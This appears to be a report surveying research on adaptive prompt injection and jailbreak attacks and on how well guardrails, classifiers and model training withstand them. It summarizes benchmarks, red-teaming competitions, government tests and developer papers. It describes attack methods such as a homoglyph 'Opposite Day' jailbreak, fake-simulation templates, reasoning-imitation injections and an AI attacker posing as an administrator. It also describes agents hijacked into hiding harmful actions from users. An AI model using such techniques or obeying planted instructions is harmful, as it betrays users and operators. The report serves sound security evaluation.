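In both of these studies, the adaptive attacks used more queries, better attack models and often more knowledge of the target than the static attacks did. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, isolated one of these factors.

In each of 21 scenarios, a language model did an office job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controlled part of what it read. An attacking model had up to 15 rounds per battle to make the defending model break a rule. The attacker remembered earlier rounds and saw the replies, while the defender started afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles.

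Jain and colleagues then scored the same transcripts in two ways. In the first round alone, attackers won 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, they won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which they revised in the later text.) The number of successes was still climbing when the battles ended at round 15.

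Extra rounds give an attacker more tries as well as more information, so the researchers ran a further test on three of the scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while one that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the attacker gained mainly by learning from its failures.

The successful attacks were also fairly specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning sequences, 67% of trials succeeded against the model that the sequence had originally beaten, compared with 12% against the other two models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Attacks collected on one product are therefore a weak test of another, even if no guardrail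 has been trained on them.

They also tried adding a paragraph that instructed the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. It lowered the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26% of battles across six scenarios, but this average conceals large differences between them. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario where an author tries to get a paper accepted by forging a change to the reviewers' scores, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the attacker tries to extract a previous user's password.

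These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but 15 rounds is a small budget. A broader definition of a leak, which includes secrets that the model mentions while refusing to reveal them, raises the number of successes from 108 to 152. The models only wrote out decisions and never operated real tools.

### How far the twelve results reach

Nasr and colleagues used only 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so the 71% figure for PIGuard has a margin of error of about ten points either way. They drew the scenarios from three of the benchmark's four settings, leaving out banking because they considered its tasks less realistic. For Protect AI's detector, they excluded cases in which the filter deleted the information the attacker wanted to steal.

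Most of the twelve guardrails came from published research, and Model Armor was the only proprietary one. The researchers left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their finding that none of the twelve is robust therefore doesn't cover the designs most likely to withstand attack.

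Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that people often helped to produce the attacks in the twelve-guardrail study, so other researchers can't easily reproduce them. AutoDojo is a cheaper automated test. Its attacker has no information about which guardrail is present, gets feedback only on whether an injection worked, and has to write one text that works across several user requests. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time. That is well below PIGuard's 49% to 71% in the earlier study, as one would expect from a weaker attacker. Attacks worked best when the user had left the action open, for instance by telling the agent to follow whatever instructions a message contained.

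Other teams have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but usually by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retests seven of the original twelve guardrails on the small model Qwen3-4B. The highest success rates averaged 22% under static attacks and 42% under adaptive ones.

Automated attacks can also be weak. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran two standard methods on 80 AgentDojo task pairs with no added guardrail. On Qwen3-4B, a search method succeeded in 45% of attempts and a gradient method in 24%. Against GPT-5, the search method succeeded on only 30% of pairs even with four attempts at each, and strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to it. Tramèr also worked on the twelve-guardrail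 study, so these lower figures don't come from a skeptic of adaptive attacks.

### New guardrails in 2026

Some developers of newer guardrails have responded by making narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method for agents and limits its robustness claims to static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, using the program from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). In most configurations no attack succeeded, so the attacking model had nothing to learn from. The developers chose not to count the runs rather than report a success rate of zero, reasoning that a failed optimization is not evidence of robustness.

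The PISmith team's experience supports that decision. When they trained an attacking model against an 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign with the standard algorithm, its score stayed near zero because it had settled on the few texts that happened to work and stopped trying others. The team then changed the training to keep the model exploring and to give more weight to rare successes, and its score rose steadily against the same target. They tested eight guardrails in all and found none that resisted adaptive attacks while keeping high utility.

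Other developers design the adaptive test themselves. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes passages unrelated to the user's question. Its developers tested it against a hypothetical attacker who knows the whole algorithm and plants two on-topic passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. This is better than reusing old attack texts, but it tests only one idea, the developers' own, and no program revised the attack when it failed.

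Progent, one of the ten guardrails in AutoDojo, came closest to withstanding automated attacks in an independent test. It restricts which tools the agent may call, based on the user's request, and doesn't try to recognize attacks. Five of the ten guardrails kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and Ma and colleagues raised that rate against all of those five except Progent. Their attacker was cheap, however, and a stronger one might do better.

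*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for secrets hidden in a model's instructions. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every guardrail that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks against it. Such a check suits a password that the operator can specify in advance, but it's much harder to write one that recognizes a misleading summary.

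Models have become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and a list of the best attempts. The agents tried to make the model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. A harmless goal makes the attack easier, because the model can't reject the action as dangerous, but Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker could chain several harmless actions into a harmful one.

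The strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in at least 90 of the 100 scenarios against six of the seven models tested, including the open-weight Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It succeeded against the seventh, Gemini 4 Argon itself, in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than any of the models in the 2025 tests, but an operator could hardly call it safe.

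When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded in any scenario within 150 queries. A tester who had only those models would have reported a success rate of zero, even though the attack was adaptive. Keeping a record of what had worked also helped. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started each one without such a record, and in 95% when it could build one up during the test.

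Google ran these tests on its own models with its external filters switched off, so they measure the effect of training alone. The researchers separately tested the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with all protections on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A publicly available attack program succeeded in 2 scenarios, and a version of the researchers' own attacker, running on GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 with only 25 queries per scenario.

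## What human red-teamers found

An adaptive attacker can also be a person who reads the reply to a failed attempt, guesses what went wrong and tries something else. For most of the history of language models, people did this better than programs. Researchers have tested the models by hiring experienced red-teamers and by holding public competitions with prizes, which the Pentagon has also tried.

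### Professionals with half an hour per request

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues had professional red-teamers at the data company Scale AI attack four guardrails meant to stop jailbreaks (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked in an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's parameters or output probabilities, and could continue a conversation for as many turns as they liked.

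Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get an answer to one of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. If the first got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An answer counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it harmful.

The table shows the share of requests that human red-teamers got answered, next to the results of six automated attacks. RR is the technique behind Circuit Breakers. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, and LAT trains a model while disturbing its internal activations. Cygnet is a closed commercial model, and its automated figures come from a different test by its developers.

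| Guardrail | People | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated attacks used a single message, whereas 92% of the human red-teamers' successful attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn. In one example, a red-teamer asked why cigarettes are harmful and got a sensible answer. The red-teamer then wrote, in characters that only look like ordinary letters, that it was Opposite Day and asked the model to reverse all its advice. The model produced a text on the benefits of smoking.

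The people had more turns as well as human judgment, so the comparison changes two things at once. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a contest between people and programs, and note that the people cost far more. The automated attacks of 2024 were also weak. A year later, a reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues got past Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request.

The automated results were also a poor guide to which guardrail was stronger. Cygnet looked more robust than RR against automated attacks, but human red-teamers broke it more often. A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the guardrail. Li and colleagues published 537 multi-turn jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive or export-controlled material.

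Li and colleagues separately tested RMU, a training method meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted that limit and stopped the test after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. RMU had evidently hidden much of the knowledge rather than removed it, since no wording could have brought back knowledge the model had lost.

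### A competition with $20,000 in prizes

Over 500 people took part in the public red-teaming test run by Nasr and colleagues. In each challenge, an AgentDojo agent worked on a user's task, and the participant wrote text to plant in material the agent would read. Participants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and were then told whether the attack had worked. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter attacks after they had succeeded.

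The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a guardrail might be present. Participants therefore had less information than an attacker would have under Kerckhoffs's rule, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every guardrail. Participants still beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

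Nasr and colleagues also published the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each of five guardrails, using one pair of tasks per guardrail. The table shows some of these rates.

| Guardrail | Model | Success per submission without it | Success per submission with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
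| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In 17 of the 30 published comparisons, attacks succeeded at a higher rate against the guarded system. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was more than twice as high with PromptGuard as without it. A filter could hardly make a model easier to attack, so the difference more likely comes from the attackers. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so better attackers may have spent more time on the guarded one, or people may have reused an attack they had already perfected on the unguarded one.

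The fall with MELON is easier to believe because the rate dropped on five of the six models, usually by a lot. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, successes fell from about one submission in 9 to one in 250. MELON seems to have made successful attacks much harder to find, but not impossible.

The rates of 0.0% look inconsistent with the statement that participants beat every challenge, and Nasr and colleagues do not explain them. Rounding could be the reason, because a single success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. So could a difference in scoring rules. The competition counted an attack only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the totals in the main text count any attack that achieved the attacker's task. An injection that hijacked the agent but ruined the user's work would therefore count only in the main-text totals. GPT-5's rate was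 0.0% even without Protect AI's detector, so that row gives no evidence about the detector.

### Hundreds of people against one program

Nasr and colleagues compared human red-teamers with their evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its budget of 800 queries.

This comparison favors the human attackers because it treats the whole crowd as a single attacker. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The program ran only once on each scenario, and restarts would probably have helped it.

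Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. On this evidence, the program was roughly as good as one dedicated person.

Success rates per submission, by contrast, understate the risk. Nasr and colleagues point out that many submissions may come from beginners, or from people who send the same text over and over, perhaps with a script. Their failed attempts lower the rate without making the system safer. If someone fails 199 times and then finds an attack that works reliably, the rate is 0.5%, but they can now use that attack at will.

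Neither figure measures the chance that a particular adversary will succeed. A foreign intelligence service that assigned a team to one target and let its members share what they learned would probably do better than the best individual in the competition.

### Larger competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much bigger competition, which ran for a month in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

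An attack succeeded if it made an agent violate a policy it had been told to follow. In one of the 44 scenarios, participants had to get an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to make an agent selling insulin charge ten times the legal maximum. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation they tested.

The organizers call all of these attacks prompt injections, but many came from the user of the chat and so count as jailbreaks in this report. Attacks typed into the chat worked in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in outside data. Overall, attacks worked in 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts, because a session can contain many attempts.

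Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. If an organization relies on several models, the same attack could therefore work on more than one of them.

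The follow-up competition covered only planted instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models over three weeks, in scenarios where agents used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

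The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The rate was higher among formal submissions, at 12.8%, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across scenarios and each had had the same 0.5% chance, participants should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in only 35%, so their successes must have been concentrated in a few tasks on which Opus was weak. An operator would want to know which tasks those are, but an average per attempt doesn't show this.

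Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks across the models. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Attacks collected on weaker products are therefore an especially poor test of a strong one.

These conditions favored the attackers in some ways. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organizers asked vendors to switch off their external filters, and most models ran with reasoning disabled. But each attack had only a single turn, and the attackers could not change a planted text once the agent had begun to act.

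### What a crowd can and cannot provide

Competitions are good at finding ideas that nobody had thought to test. In the 2026 competition, one participant wrote a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation and included a fake control panel. With only small changes to the wording, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search that tried many encodings, languages and disguises, but they noticed no entirely new strategies in its output.

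Human tests are hard to repeat because the participants change. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a rerun without some of them might give quite different numbers. Saved attacks are not fully repeatable either. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where 50% or more worked again, a sizable share did not.

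A competition also can't establish an upper limit on the risk. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of leveling off before the competition closed. Participants failed to break Opus in 24 scenarios, but nobody knows in how many of those it would have held against another 12,000 attempts, or against people with more to gain than prize money.

### Whether programs have caught up

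Early evidence suggested that automation helps. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzes attempts at the challenges on Crucible, a site for practicing attacks on AI systems. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Fully automated attacks did best, at 76.9%. But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, which may explain some of the advantage.

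The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI. In scenarios from the 2026 competition, its attacker GPT-Red had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, while OpenAI puts the rate for people at 13%.

OpenAI's 13% figure cannot be the result for the whole crowd and looks more like an average over individual human attacks. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, and their collection includes 109 against GPT-5.1, so participants must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 was in only the second half of the competition. GPT-Red still scores well above 32%, but its lead over the crowd is smaller than the gap between the published figures.

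A test with a less specialized attacker may be a better guide to the current situation. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, to write a single attack for each scenario without trying it on the target first. It did about as well as the human red-teamers on average, and considerably better when OpenAI let it test and revise its attacks.

GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI gave it a description of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, and a simulation to practice on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut a price to 50 cents, ordered an expensive new item to be sold for the same price, and canceled another customer's order.

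Programs now seem to beat the typical competitor when they are given the target and the goal. Inventing new kinds of attack is a different skill, and OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. One of GPT-Red's best methods was planting text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. OpenAI describes this method as independently novel when GPT-Red discovered it, but participants in Zou and colleagues' competition were already using a version of it in spring 2025.

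Programs also tend to repeat whatever has worked. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many models with different strengths encouraged it to search for each model's particular weakness.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, a newer model it had trained against GPT-Red, by replaying the competition's human attacks, and none succeeded. When GPT-Red adapted its attacks to GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts still succeeded.

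## Tests of and real attacks on commercial products

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a bare model or a single guardrail. A commercial product usually has more layers: the company trains its model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for signs of misuse and suspends some of them. Government investigators and the developers themselves have tested products with more of these layers in place, and a few real attackers have attacked them.

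### Four covert tests by GAO

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans from the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators used two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

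All four platforms produced a usable plan in under 12 hours. In every test, the platform's safeguards refused a request, removed material or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The guardrails therefore detected a problem in all four cases but did not stop the investigators from continuing. A company that counted each refusal as a success would have recorded successes in tests that the attacker eventually won.

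ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the companies told GAO they test their systems continually, keep extending their safeguards and have several layers of security. All four also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but GAO's results can't confirm it because they come from tests of the older versions.

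Four tests can't establish a failure rate. If the guardrails withstood half of all such attempts, four attempts would still all succeed one time in 16, so GAO could have gotten its result even with guardrails that often work. The result would be very unlikely if the guardrails nearly always worked. At a 90% rate of withstanding attempts, all four would succeed one time in 10,000.

GAO ran each platform once, on one scenario, and did not reveal which platform gave which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank products. The 12-hour limit is also hard to generalize, since GAO notes that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience. The tests don't measure how much the platforms added to what the same investigators could have found with a search engine. The attacker was the account holder in all four cases, so the tests covered only jailbreaks and provide no evidence about planted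 instructions.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts that a developer has published of planted instructions. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which runs a set of adaptive attacks against each new version of Gemini.

In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation. An attacker has planted text in it to make Gemini send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the user said earlier, so the same text has to work across many conversations. A program refines candidate texts against Gemini, and the researchers then try the best one on conversations the program has never used. The success rate is the share of those conversations in which Gemini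 sends out the private information.

Developing an attack text that worked most of the time against Gemini 2.0 without a guardrail cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues then tried eight guardrails with three attack programs, for 24 combinations. Texts developed against the guarded model did at least as well as texts developed against the unguarded one in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some guardrails give the attack program poor feedback without making the model safer. A tester should therefore run both adaptive and static attacks and report the higher success rate, because an adaptive attack that gets stuck can make a guardrail look better than a static attack would.

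For Gemini 2.5, Google generated many thousands of successful attacks and trained the model to carry on with the user's task instead. The researchers first replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Then they let the attack programs adapt to Gemini 2.5:

| Where the text is planted | Attack program | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
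|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic generate ordinary prose, while Beam Search builds strings of random tokens. After Google's training, the attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but much of that drop came from Beam Search, and a real attacker would use whichever program worked best. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for the email function but only 5 for the calendar. The training examples included email but not the calendar, which may explain some of the difference.

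The training also didn't lengthen the search. TAP found its best text against Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries in each scenario, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

A much simpler measure did more in the calendar scenario. Adding a warning after the planted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning and a little from the training. But the warning interferes when users want an assistant to share private information, with an airline for example. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it might work less well against an attack with several steps than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action.

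These figures are for the core model. The public version of Gemini has further guardrails, which should lower the rates, but the researchers do not say by how much.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best record of guardrails improving over time is for the filters Anthropic built to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how the filters work. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates example conversations for each topic, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these conversations. One reads the user's prompt, and the other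 scores the answer after every token and can cut it off partway through.

The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without training would need reliable help with many steps, so an attack that extracts one answer is much less dangerous than one that extracts them all.

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours on it. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to that of an unguarded model's answers, nobody got more than six.

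One report at first seemed to describe a completely successful attack. The filter had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error, which only a test of the whole product could have found, let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be a usable product. Anthropic's next version raised the share of ordinary requests refused by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but this test was static. The thousands of hours of human effort went into testing the prototype, so a buyer who read only the headline figures could easily credit the later version with both that testing and the low rate of false alarms.

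In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels, each a forbidden question. The Decoder reports that someone passed all eight within six days, by which time participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours in total. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work, reports that in the end four of the 339 participants passed every level, and one of those four had a universal jailbreak.

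The 3,700 hours overstate the time it took to break the system, because they include the hours of everyone who failed. The average was about 11 hours per participant. The winners may have spent more than that, but surely far less than the total.

### A year of improvements to the same filters

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four versions of the system, again with paid red-teamers but this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

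| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers had beaten the earlier system by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or by having the model disguise its answer. The output filter could not recognize a disguised answer because it did not have the question. The exchange classifier fixes this by reading the question and answer together, but it uses 50% more compute. The two-stage version reduces compute by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers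 the main model produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage.

Red-teamers also took longer to succeed. They found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the production version in about 1,736 hours of work, although one person found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours.

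The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so finding only one is no evidence that the production version is any stronger. Cunningham and colleagues do establish that Anthropic got similar or better protection for a small fraction of the cost, with very few false alarms. This matters because a company may well switch off a filter that is expensive or annoys its customers.

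The prize program didn't find every universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues, which needs only yes-or-no feedback, also produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers, and it got past the filter on prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from any human-written attack.

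Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker may get worse answers than an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising techniques to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without them, 49% with one and 32% with the other. The researchers aren't very reassured by this, because the wide gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

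Anthropic both built and tested these systems. The filters cover only the weapons named in their constitution and were not designed to detect other attacks, such as a planted instruction that makes an agent forward an email.

### What the UK institute found in every system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, stress-tests safeguards in partnership with the leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. With these attacks, the guarded models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

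The effort required has risen considerably, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with a public jailbreak. The newer one took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This is the strongest independent evidence that guardrails can make attacks harder, because AISI's experts adapted to each system, tried hard, and used the same measure both times. A 40-fold increase in the time needed would deter many people. Anyone who can search the internet can find and use a public jailbreak in 10 minutes, but inventing a new one takes skill as well as time.

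AISI's comparison covers only two systems and one topic, which is among the most heavily defended. On other topics, its testers often found jailbreaks much more easily, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. This probably helps explain GAO's results, since neither of GAO's scenarios concerned biology.

AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses and where it uses them. More capable models are not automatically safer; in data from the 2025 competition on agents, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer can't fix that copy afterwards.

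Seven hours is one working day for one expert, which would matter much less to an intelligence service than to a hobbyist. AISI's hours and Anthropic's can't be combined into a single curve because they were measured differently. AISI timed its own specialists, Anthropic's red-teamers reported their own time, and the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration are the total for all its participants. Automation complicates the comparison further, since an attacker who already has a working attack program pays only to run it.

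AISI argues that safeguards can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and common, and so give governments and companies time to prepare. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

### Repeated attempts in the American tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of agent hijacking in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The tests used the AgentDojo benchmark with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time.

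The center also repeated its attacks, making 25 attempts at each task. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* notes that the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% with repeats. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the rate to about 82%. The attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time on some tasks and succeeded almost at once on others.

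In a follow-up a year later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. Neither round tested a complete product with its filters and account monitoring, so the results measure only the models' own resistance to planted instructions.

### Comparing products on the same terms

A buyer can't tell from GAO's anonymous results or the companies' own reports which product is harder to break. To compare products, the research organization FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 what it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four models, under identical conditions, into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

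That agrees with AISI's finding that protection depends heavily on the company. "Held" means that these testers found no reliable jailbreak, though a better-funded attacker might find one. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defenses that some developers already use in their products. If FAR.AI is right, the weaker products could become considerably harder to break without new research.

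Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models for chemical and biological misuse. It uses attacks from the public red-teaming competitions that the company runs, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds against a model. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. It was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons.

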